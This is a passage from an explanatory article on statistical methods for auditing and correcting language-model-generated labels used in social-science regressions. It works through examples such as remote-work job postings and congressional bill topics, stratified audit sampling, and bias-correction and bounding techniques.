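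| Total | 4,787 | 30,831 | 35,618 |

The false positive rate was just under 1 percent, but the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs. Researchers often check a model by reading some of the units it labelled yes. Here, the model would have passed that check, because 88 percent of its yes labels matched the employer's and about 95 percent were right according to the text of the posting.

The missed jobs also paid about 8 percent more than the remote jobs the model found, even among postings with a similar mix of industries and experience levels. The model usually detected remote work when it was mentioned at the top of a short posting. It often missed a single mention in the middle or at the end of a long posting, and better-paid jobs tend to have longer postings. It missed 45 percent of remote jobs in the shortest fifth of postings and 63 percent in the longest fifth.

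These misses distort both sides of the comparison by moving well-paid jobs from the remote group to the other group. The estimated pay gap was 0.086 log points, and Farahat's audit raised it to about 0.14. When Farahat used the employers' field to fix only the false positives, the estimate fell slightly, from 0.086 to 0.077. Fixing only the misses raised it to 0.153, close to the 0.150 that the employers' labels give.

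A simple random audit would probably not have revealed this. Of 250 random postings, about 33 would be remote, and the model would have missed about 18 of those. The standard deviation of log pay among similar remote jobs is roughly 0.5, judging by Farahat's figures. The margin of error on the difference in log pay between the 18 missed jobs and the 15 found ones would be about 0.34, four times the difference.

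Even though Farahat audited 650 postings, the 95 percent interval for the corrected pay gap runs from about 0.08 to 0.19, which includes the original estimate of 0.086. The evidence for a serious bias comes largely from the employers' field, which covers every posting and which the correction didn't use. Most researchers don't have such a field, since they wouldn't need a language model if they did. The result also comes from one dataset and one small model, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer remote jobs.

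### Misses or false positives?

Whether misses matter more than false positives, as in the LinkedIn result, depends on how many there are of each and whether the errors are random. Farahat calculates this for a category that covers 3 percent of units, when the model misses half the units in the category. If the errors are random, false positives do more damage unless there are at least 33 misses for each one. But if the missed units have higher outcomes than the found units by a quarter of the true effect, misses do more damage once there are about three for each false positive.

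How cells should be sampled also depends on the study's purpose. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, goes to content that breaks a given rule. False positives are the main concern because, if the true share is 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent roughly doubles the estimate, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth.

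A researcher can't know in advance which error matters more, so the audit has to include units the model labelled no as well as those it labelled yes. In the San Diego study of remote work, the researchers read only the 26 postings the model had labelled remote, so nobody knows how many remote jobs the model missed among the other 974 in their random sample.

### Drawing the sample

Reading both groups takes a lot of work when the category is rare, because most of the units labelled no really are no. Researchers can reduce this work by dividing the rows into *strata*, groups that they sample separately, and reading more from the strata where errors are likely to matter. Farahat divided jobs into ten equal groups by how likely the model was to label them remote, given their industry, experience level and type of contract, then split each group by the model's actual label to get 20 strata.

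Farahat recommends starting with a pilot of 150 to 300 units, with at least two from every stratum, to get a rough estimate of how much the errors vary in each. The second wave follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule, which sets the number of units from each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors.

For example, suppose a dataset has 4,000 large towns, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2 dollars, and 1,000 small towns, where it is 12 dollars. Multiplying the number of towns in each group by its standard deviation gives 8,000 and 12,000, so 40 percent of the audit should come from large towns and 60 percent from small ones. An audit of 500 towns would include 200 large and 300 small. A simple random sample of 500 would contain about 400 large and 100 small, and would need twice as many towns to estimate the average error as precisely.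 For a regression coefficient, the rule uses the standard deviation of the errors' effects on that coefficient instead of the standard deviation of the errors.

If the pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the rule would assign it no further reading, which is risky when the stratum is large. In the LinkedIn data, 28,500 postings had no "remote" label from the model and no remote-work keyword in the text. After the first readings, the upper limit from the rule of three was 3.3 percent, so about 940 of these postings could still have been remote. That many could move one of Farahat's corrected estimates by 0.03 to 0.08 log points. Farahat therefore used this upper limit instead of zero when planning the second wave. In the end, none of the 336 postings read from this stratum was remote, which lowered the limit to 0.9 percent.

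Researchers must also record each unit's probability of selection, because an uneven sample gives the wrong average unless they weight it. In the audit of 500 towns, each large town had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it should count as 20 towns. Each small town had a 3 in 10 chance and should count as about 3.3. If the model makes no errors in large towns and its values are 3 dollars too low in small ones, the unweighted average error is −1.80 dollars. The weighted average is −0.60 dollars, which is correct for the whole dataset. If the sample is drawn in several waves, researchers need the probability that a unit is selected in at least one. A town with a 2 percent chance in the pilot and a 10 percent chance in the second wave has an overall chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 percent. Dell and Rambachan recommend publishing these probabilities with the data, since other researchers can't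 reuse the audit properly without them.

The sampling probabilities can also come from another model. Dobi and colleagues use an existing risk score to decide which Pinterest posts to sample, but the score does not affect how they label the posts. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. However, relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In their simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, but sampling in proportion to its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as that, because the few low-scoring posts in the sample then had very large weights.

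### Why keyword filters don't work

When a category is rare, social scientists often audit only the texts that contain certain keywords. Suppose a researcher wants to find social media posts about inflation and checks only posts that contain the words "inflation" or "prices". A post that complains about grocery bills without using either word has no chance of selection. The researcher therefore learns nothing about the model's errors on such posts, and weighting can't fix this, because a post with zero probability of selection would need an infinite weight.

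Dell and Rambachan point out that a model's errors are probably related to the words in the text, so its accuracy on posts with the keyword may differ from its accuracy on the rest. If people with low incomes write about groceries more often than about "inflation", and the model misses the posts about groceries, a regression on income would be biased, but an audit of posts with the keyword would not reveal those errors. Restricting the whole study to posts with the keyword would make the audit valid for those posts but leave out many relevant ones.

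Keywords are still useful for forming strata, as in the LinkedIn audit, provided every stratum has some chance of selection. Dell and Rambachan suggest other ways to find informative texts, such as sampling more heavily where several models disagree or where one model is unsure. Researchers can also measure similarity of meaning, as Hansen's test does, and give texts close in meaning to "this post is about inflation" a higher probability of selection.

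### What the readers should see

People who read the audit sample should not see the outcome. If they know a job pays well and expect remote jobs to pay well, they may interpret an ambiguous posting as remote. The reference values would then contain an error related to pay, the kind of error the audit is supposed to detect.

Farahat has some evidence that this happens. Farahat read 200 of the postings with the salary visible and later reread them without it. The relationship between pay and being called remote was about three times as steep when the salary was visible. The 95 percent interval for the difference only just excludes zero, so this is suggestive at best, but hiding the outcome takes little effort. It does require some care, because Farahat's first method, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay, also removed the information about remote work in 6 to 12 percent of postings.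 Deleting only the amounts solved the problem.

Readers should also commit to their answers before seeing the model's label. *RITE* (2026), a study of AI agents for online shopping, had three people judge each of 100 attempts at a task and then locked their answers. The majority thought that 89 attempts had succeeded, while the automatic judge had passed only 69. The two disagreed on 24 attempts, and the automatic judge was stricter on 22 of them. An accuracy figure of 76 percent would have hidden the fact that the errors were mostly in one direction. Once participants saw the automatic labels and the reasons for them, they agreed with 84 percent. This isn't quite the same measure as the majority vote, but it suggests that some people would have accepted the automatic label if they had seen it first.

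At least two readers should work independently, because their disagreements show where the coding rule is unclear. In the LinkedIn audit, the readers agreed on only 67 to 73 percent of postings at first. Most disagreements were about the definition, such as whether "remote" means some days at home or no office at all. Farahat settled them by writing one rule and applying it to every posting. Each reader also had to quote the phrase that decided the answer.

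In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) warn that researchers who label their own data may unconsciously favour their hypotheses, and recommend using independent assistants. They also found that trained annotators agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When the reference values are wrong

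An audit has the same weakness as a comparison with an outside survey, because the error regression estimates the model's bias minus the reader's. Random mistakes by the reader only add noise. But if the reader and the model both add museum spending to the library figures in Democratic towns, their mistakes cancel out and the audit shows no bias.

A reader's mistakes also distort accuracy figures. If a model and a reader each get 90 percent of yes-or-no labels right and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 82 percent, which makes the model look worse than it is. Shared mistakes make the model look better, just as they inflate the agreement between two models. Cheng and colleagues show that agreement with human labels can rise either because a model's labels become more accurate or because the model reproduces people's mistakes.

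A reader's mistakes especially distort estimates for rare categories. In the stratum of 28,500 LinkedIn postings, each of the 336 readings stood for about 85 postings on average. If a reader had wrongly marked one posting as remote, the audit's estimate would have included about 85 remote jobs that didn't exist.

Official fields contain mistakes too. When the model labelled a posting remote and the employer's field did not, the text supported the model's label 86 percent of the time, presumably because the employer had forgotten to tick the box. The 55 percent miss rate depends on treating the field as correct. Only about 27 percent of the supposed misses had text stating that the job was remote, and 51 percent had no information either way. The model missed far fewer jobs under a rule based only on the text. Farahat ran the correction twice, once using the employer's field for postings with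 no information in the text and once counting them as not remote. The pay gap was 0.136 in the first run and 0.138 in the second, so this choice hardly affects the conclusion.

Having two readers vote doesn't solve the problem if they find the same texts difficult. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated datasets of 50,000 units in which two human coders labelled a random tenth and made correlated mistakes because some items were hard for both. When the researchers treated the coders' combined label as the truth, the estimates were far too low, and none of the 95 percent intervals contained the true slope in any of the three scenarios.

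Chew and Williams recommend that an expert review most of the audited units on which the coders disagree and a random selection of those on which they agree. Without the random selection, nobody would discover the mistakes that both coders make. Researchers also have to record the probability of expert review. In Chew and Williams's simulations, reviewing 10 to 25 percent of the audited units worked well. The expert's own bias remains, and collecting more labels by the same standard won't remove it.

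The LinkedIn audit has a similar weakness, because Anthropic's model Claude did the first reading. Farahat, the only other reader, made or reconciled the final decisions. Claude's decisions about which jobs were remote barely changed when the salary was visible, which is an advantage over a human reader. But Claude and Qwen may overlook the same brief mentions of remote work in long postings. Farahat checked a random sample of 38 postings that Claude had classified as on-site or uninformative, and found no mistakes that would change whether a job counted as remote. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

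## Can a distorted estimate be repaired?

A researcher with an audit sample can usually remove the bias from an estimate, at the cost of a wider confidence interval. When the model's values are the outcome, the plug-in slope equals the true slope plus the slope from regressing the errors on x. The audit sample provides an estimate of that error slope, so the researcher can subtract it:

corrected slope = plug-in slope − error slope

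Ludwig and colleagues point out that this takes only two regressions, one of the model's values on x in the unaudited rows and one of the errors on x in the audited rows.

Suppose the plug-in slope is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.005, and the error slope is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.015. The corrected slope is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The two slopes come from independent samples, so their variances add, and the corrected slope's standard error is √(0.005² + 0.015²), or about 0.016. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for the plug-in slope.

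Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the audit. Having the model label a hundred times as many rows would lower the standard error only from 0.016 to 0.015, but doubling the number of audited rows would lower it to about 0.012. If the audited rows are also in the main regression, the two slopes are correlated and the researcher can't simply add their variances. The researcher can instead estimate the standard error with a bootstrap, which means redrawing the rows at random many times, repeating the whole correction each time and measuring how much the result varies.

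When the model's values are the regressor, their errors change both the covariance and the variance in the slope formula, so subtracting slopes doesn't work. Ludwig and colleagues correct the covariance and the variance separately, then divide. Suppose the recorded regressor has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 0.50 with the outcome, so the plug-in slope is 0.40. If the audit shows that errors added 0.25 to the variance and nothing to the covariance, the corrected slope is 0.50/1.00, or 0.50. If differential errors also added 0.20 to the covariance, the corrected slope is 0.30/1.00, or 0.30. The procedure removes both attenuation and differential error. The corrected slope can be unstable when the audit is small and the model is noisy, because the variance in the denominator is then a rough estimate.

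### Why the model can be wrong

The error slope in the audit is the slope of the model's values minus the slope of the reference values, so the correction can also be written as

corrected slope = reference slope in the audit + (model's slope in the unaudited rows − model's slope in the audit)

The part in brackets averages zero because the researcher drew the audit at random, which makes the audited and unaudited rows alike on average. This holds however bad the model is, so the correction is valid without any assumption about the model. If the model answers "no" for every bill, both slopes in the brackets are zero, and the researcher gets the estimate from the human labels alone.

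The model's accuracy affects only the precision of the corrected estimate. Suppose half of 5,000 bills have Democratic sponsors, 15 percent concern health, and people have labelled a random 250. With those human labels alone, the standard error of the slope on party is about 0.045. If 5 percent of the model's labels are wrong, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.030, which would take about 560 human labels to match without the model.

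Rare categories can reverse this result. For a topic that covers 1 percent of bills, with 2 percent of the model's labels wrong, the human labels alone give a standard error of about 0.013 and the correction gives about 0.018. Wrong labels outnumber real cases, so the model's labels add more noise than information. The researcher can refine the correction by multiplying the part in brackets by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the audit. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model's labels.

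Correction also makes it less tempting to search for a convenient prompt. Ludwig and colleagues note that, after correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the same slope. These estimates still differ by chance, so reporting only the most favourable one misleads readers.

### Three general versions

Several research groups have extended this idea beyond a simple slope. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers averages, regressions and other statistics. To estimate an average, it takes the mean of the model's values over all rows, then adds the mean of the reference value minus the model's value over the audited rows.

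Design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues, also handles audits in which some rows have a higher chance of selection than others. It gives every row a corrected value. An unaudited row keeps the model's value, and an audited row gets

model's value + (reference value − model's value)/probability of selection

Suppose the model enters 45 dollars of library spending for a town that really spends 30, and the town had a 1 in 10 chance of being audited. If the town is audited, its corrected value is 45 − 15/0.1, or −105 dollars. That figure makes no sense for one town, but the correction is right on average. If one of ten such towns is audited, nine keep the value 45 and one gets −105, so their mean is 30. The researcher then uses the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

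Carlson and Dell's framework, which Dell and Rambachan explain, treats this as a missing-data problem. The reference value is missing from every row that nobody audited, and the model's value is a guess at it. The main assumption is that audited and unaudited rows are comparable once the researcher accounts for whatever determined their chance of being audited. Carlson and Dell derive corrections for ordinary regressions, instrumental variables and comparisons of changes over time, whether the model's values are the outcome, the regressor or both.

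All three versions require every row to have some chance of being selected for the audit. The researcher must also fix the model and prompt in advance or tune them on other rows. If the researcher improves the prompt by studying the audited cells, the model will make fewer errors there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

The framework also covers indices built from many documents, such as newspaper indices of policy uncertainty. People can check single articles, but the regression uses the yearly share of articles. Carlson and Dell first use the audit to correct each year's share. The corrected share is still noisy, but its error is close to classical, so the researcher can undo the attenuation with the usual formula.

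Dell and Rambachan give a formula by Broska and colleagues for how many human labels a corrected average is worth. If n of N rows have reference values, and ρ is the correlation between the reference values and the model's predictions, the equivalent number is

n × N/(n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²))

The table applies it to an audit of 250 cells.

| Correlation | Equivalent human labels, 5,000 rows | Equivalent human labels, 5 million rows |
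|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 330 | 330 |
| 0.70 | 470 | 490 |
| 0.90 | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| 0.95 | 1,750 | 2,560 |

Having a thousand times as many documents adds little information unless the model is very accurate. A researcher with millions of documents but only 250 reference values effectively has a study of a few hundred or a few thousand documents.

### The test on congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction in the same simulations they used to measure the coverage of plug-in regressions. In each of the 1,000 draws of 5,000 bills, they also revealed the human labels for a random 250 and computed the corrected slope. The target was again the slope from the human labels on all 10,000 bills.

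The table reports bias in standard deviations of the estimate, and the range covers the middle 90 percent of the combinations of topic, sponsor characteristic and prompt. For coverage, it shows the median, with the 5th percentile in brackets.

| Model | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.90 to 2.21 | −0.06 to 0.07 | 82% (38%) | 93% (91%) |
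| GPT-4o | −1.41 to 1.51 | −0.06 to 0.05 | 92% (64%) | 93% (90%) |
| GPT-5 mini | −1.65 to 1.57 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 91% (59%) | 93% (90%) |
| GPT-5 nano | −2.08 to 2.09 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 78% (39%) | 93% (91%) |

The correction removed essentially all the bias. With 1,000 draws, chance alone would produce bias estimates between about −0.05 and 0.05 even if the true bias were zero. The confidence intervals contained the true value slightly less often than the intended 95 percent, so they were a little too narrow. Median coverage fell to about 90 percent with only 125 human labels and rose to 94 percent with 500. Small audits probably contain too few errors for the usual standard errors to be reliable.

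Ludwig and colleagues also compared the corrected estimate with one based on the 250 human labels alone. They measured mean squared error, the average squared distance from the target, which counts both bias and noise. The corrected estimate had the lower error in every combination. Its advantage was clear with 125, 250 or 500 human labels and had mostly disappeared with 1,250. When the topic was the regressor instead of the outcome, the corrected estimate had the lower error in many but not all combinations.

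The plug-in estimate can still sometimes be closer to the truth than the corrected one. In the health example above, the plug-in slope has a standard error of about 0.010 and the corrected slope about 0.030. If the plug-in slope had a bias of 1.5 standard errors, it would typically be off by 0.018, compared with 0.030 for the corrected slope. But its confidence interval would be wrong, and without an audit the researcher couldn't know that the bias was so small.

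### Do corrections hide real effects?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the test of 37 labelling tasks described earlier, reports a much less favourable result. It compared 21 ways of using human labels, including design-based supervised learning and a related method called confidence-driven inference. In confidence-driven inference, people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong, and the method estimates how much weight to give the model's labels.

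Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, left the rate of false findings at 30 to 38 percent. A correction called confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and another, design-based supervised learning, also lowered it a lot. But the corrections raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20 percent.

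Most of this is compatible with the results for the bills. Baumann and colleagues scored each method only on whether it reached the right conclusion about statistical significance. Suppose the true slope in the health example is 0.04. A regression using human labels for all 5,000 bills would detect it about 98 percent of the time. The corrected estimate would detect it about 26 percent of the time, and 250 human labels alone about 14 percent. The correction would therefore miss the effect most of the time, even though it is unbiased, has good coverage and is more precise than the human labels alone. An uncorrected regression misses fewer effects partly because its intervals are too narrow, which is also why it produces so many false findings.

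The results still conflict on whether the correction is better than human labels alone. It was better on the bills, but human labels alone did better on average in the 37 tasks. The difference in scoring can't fully explain this, since a more precise estimate with correct coverage should also detect more effects.

A likely reason is that the model's labels were less useful in many of the 37 tasks. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with as many as 48 categories into yes-or-no labels, so many of the labels must have been rare, and corrections help least with rare labels. By contrast, the five bill topics each covered between 13 and 28 percent of the bills. Some of the 37 datasets were also small, and the human labels could make up as much as 70 percent of one. The models' labels then added little, as happened with the bills once people had labelled 1,250 of 5,000. Estimating the weight from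 only 100 labels may also have added noise.

The audit gives standard errors for both the corrected estimate and the estimate from human labels alone, so a researcher can check whether the correction helps in their own dataset. If it doesn't narrow the confidence interval, using the human labels alone is simpler. The researcher should compare the standard errors and not the slopes, because choosing by slope would be another way to pick a favourable result.

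Baumann and colleagues suggest combining human and model labels without a correction when missed findings are the main concern. But when they varied the significance threshold from 0.0001 to 0.4 with 1,000 human labels, using human labels alone gave the lowest rate of false findings for any given rate of missed ones. A researcher who is more worried about missed findings can therefore use human labels alone with a looser threshold, and say so, instead of relying on a biased estimate.

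### Without reference values

Sometimes nobody can produce an audit sample. Dell and Rambachan suggest asking whether a careful reader could determine the value from the source alone. A reader can usually determine a tax rate from the text of a law, but not household consumption from a satellite image, because someone would have to visit the households. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) adds concepts such as a newspaper's political slant or the emotion in a speech, which researchers can rarely label with full confidence.

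Ludwig and colleagues answer that if a trustworthy measurement exists even in principle, researchers should pay for a small random sample of it. That seems right for most datasets built from documents, since a person can check the facts by reading the documents. The methods below suit the remaining cases, and each replaces the random sample with an assumption about how models err.

### One model as an instrument for another

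Suppose two models measure the same regressor, with random errors u₁ and u₂. The researcher can use the second model's values as an *instrument* for the first's, which means computing

slope = cov(second model's values, y)/cov(second model's values, first model's values)

If neither model's error is related to the true value, the outcome or the other model's error, the numerator is b × var(x) and the denominator is var(x), so the slope is b, with no attenuation. An ordinary regression divides by the variance of one model's values, which includes that model's noise. This estimate divides by the covariance between the two models' values, which includes only what they have in common.

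Using one model's estimates as an instrument for another's doesn't remove the errors they share. If each model's noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, an ordinary regression gives 80 percent of the true slope. The instrument gives 100 percent if the errors are independent, 89 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 84 percent if it is 0.77, as it was for the three models' forecasts described earlier. Two runs of the same model work even less well, because they differ only in their run-to-run noise. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the instrument gives the same slope as the ordinary regression.

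Yes-or-no labels cause a different problem, because their errors depend on the true value. With a 2 percent false positive rate and a 10 percent miss rate, the instrument makes the slope about 14 percent too large, even if the two models' errors are otherwise independent. Ordinary regression makes the slope too small in this case, so the true slope lies between the two estimates.

Espinal Maya (2026) used this method to study pay in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how much generative AI could help with each task, and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored a fifth of them. Using Sonnet's scores as the instrument for Haiku's raised the estimated relationship between the score and wages from 0.080 to 0.100.

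Espinal Maya regards this as direct evidence that the method removed attenuation, but that conclusion depends on the two models making independent errors. On 114 tasks, Haiku's scores correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's and only 0.41 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Espinal Maya therefore recommends instruments from the same family of models. But high agreement within a family could mean that its members make the same mistakes, in which case a model from another company would be the safer instrument.

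The prompts also never mention wages, which Espinal Maya takes to mean that the errors are unrelated to wages. But a model has learned which jobs are well paid, and may overrate how much AI helps with prestigious work. If both models do this, their errors are differential, and using one model's ratings as an instrument for the other's doesn't remove the bias.

### Splitting the documents

Canen and Enamorado build an instrument from a single model's output. The researcher randomly divides the documents into two halves and pairs each document in the first half with the most similar one in the second. The model scores both, and the second document's score serves as the instrument for the first's. The researcher can then swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two estimates to use all the outcome data.

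The method assumes that errors in different documents are independent. Under that assumption, it allows some differential error. A document's error can be related to its own outcome, because the instrument contains only the other document's error.

Using the model's answer for the most similar text as an instrument removes noise but leaves systematic error in place. Canen and Enamorado define the true value as the model's average answer for a given text, so any error that the text itself causes counts as part of that value. If a model mistakenly adds museum spending whenever a budget lists libraries and museums together, the most similar budget will probably have the same layout and the same error. A closer match strengthens the instrument but also makes a shared error more likely.

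In their simulations, the true slope was −2. With little noise, the ordinary regression typically missed it by about 0.17 at every sample size. The split-sample estimate did worse with 5,000 documents, missing by 0.25, but better with 50,000, missing by 0.09. With 20,000 documents and a lot of noise, it missed by 0.33 when the errors were independent, but by 1.43 when all the documents shared an error, hardly better than the ordinary regression's 1.50.

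Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. The original study found that speeches on topics more typical of women drew fewer reactions. The correction made most of the effects 50 to 100 percent larger. Attenuation in the original estimates would explain the increase, but without reference values we can't check whether the larger estimates are closer to the truth.

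### Error rates from somewhere else

A researcher who knows a model's error rates can work backwards from its labels. For a yes-or-no variable,

true share = (labelled share − false positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate − miss rate)

Suppose an audit of company reports in one country found a false positive rate of 2 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent. In a second country, with no audit, the model finds a lawsuit in 6.4 percent of reports. If the error rates are the same there, the true share is (6.4 − 2)/0.88, or 5 percent.

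This relies on what Dell and Rambachan call *measurement stability*, meaning that the model is as likely in one country as in the other to label a report yes when it mentions a lawsuit, and also when it doesn't. The alternative is *outcome stability*, meaning that yes labels are right equally often in both countries, and so are no labels. The two assumptions can give quite different answers. If 20 percent of reports in the first country mention a lawsuit, then 91.8 percent of its yes labels are right and 2.5 percent of its no labels are wrong. Applying those figures to the second country gives an estimated share of 8.2 percent, instead of the 5 percent estimated under measurement stability.

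Dell and Rambachan suggest choosing between measurement stability and outcome stability by asking what causes what. Measurement stability is more plausible when the fact produces the signal, as when a burning field produces smoke that a satellite detects. Outcome stability is more plausible when someone built the prediction to forecast the outcome, as with a poverty score based on phone records. A lawsuit causes a report to mention it, so measurement stability seems the better choice here. It would still fail if the second country's reports were longer, in another language or processed by a newer version of the model.

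When the label is the outcome in a regression, dividing the slope by 0.88, as in the crop-burning study described earlier, undoes the shrinkage from random mistakes, but only if the error rates are the same at every value of x. Suppose 10 percent of each party's bills concern health, but the false positive rate is 3 percent for Democratic bills and 1 percent for Republican ones. With a 10 percent miss rate for both, the labels produce a false difference of 1.8 percentage points, and dividing by 0.88 increases it to 2.0.

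With three or more models, researchers can in principle estimate the models' error rates from their pattern of agreement alone, a result that Dell and Rambachan trace to Dawid and Skene (1979). But this method requires the models' errors to be independent among items with the same true label, and the evidence on shared errors makes that hard to believe.

### Bounds that allow shared errors

The most cautious approach gives a range instead of a single estimate. Chen and colleagues let the models' errors be related in any way at all, and ask only for a minimum level of accuracy. If a model catches at least a share a of the true yeses and correctly rejects at least a share b of the true noes, then

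(labelled share + b − 1)/b ≤ true share ≤ labelled share/a

The upper limit holds because at least a share a of the true yeses are labeled yes. The lower limit holds because at most a share 1 − b of the true noes are labeled yes.

In the health bill example, the model labels 12.6 percent of Democratic bills and 9.0 percent of Republican ones as health bills. Suppose the researcher is sure that, within each party, the model catches at least 90 percent of health bills and correctly rejects at least 98 percent of the others. The true share is then between 10.8 and 14.0 percent for Democrats and between 7.1 and 10.0 percent for Republicans, a difference of between 0.8 and 6.9 points. This range is wide but entirely above zero, so health bills make up a larger share of Democratic bills than of Republican ones, even if the model's error rates differ between the parties.

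A researcher can also ask how inaccurate the model would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If the minimum levels are 85 and 97 percent instead of 90 and 98, the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 8.6 points, so its sign is no longer certain. Adding more bills wouldn't narrow this range, because its width comes from not knowing the error rates. Chen and colleagues also derive bounds for regressions in which the uncertain label is the regressor.

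Using several models can narrow the range without assuming that their errors are independent. Each model's assumed minimum accuracy gives a range, and the true share must lie where these ranges overlap. In a test on toxic comments, tracking which model gave which answer roughly halved the width of the range compared with counting votes. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed minimums is too high.

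Those minimum levels have to come from evidence outside the dataset, such as an audit of similar documents or a published benchmark. The researcher still assumes that some of what is known about one set of documents holds for another, but needs only a lower limit on accuracy, not the exact error rates.
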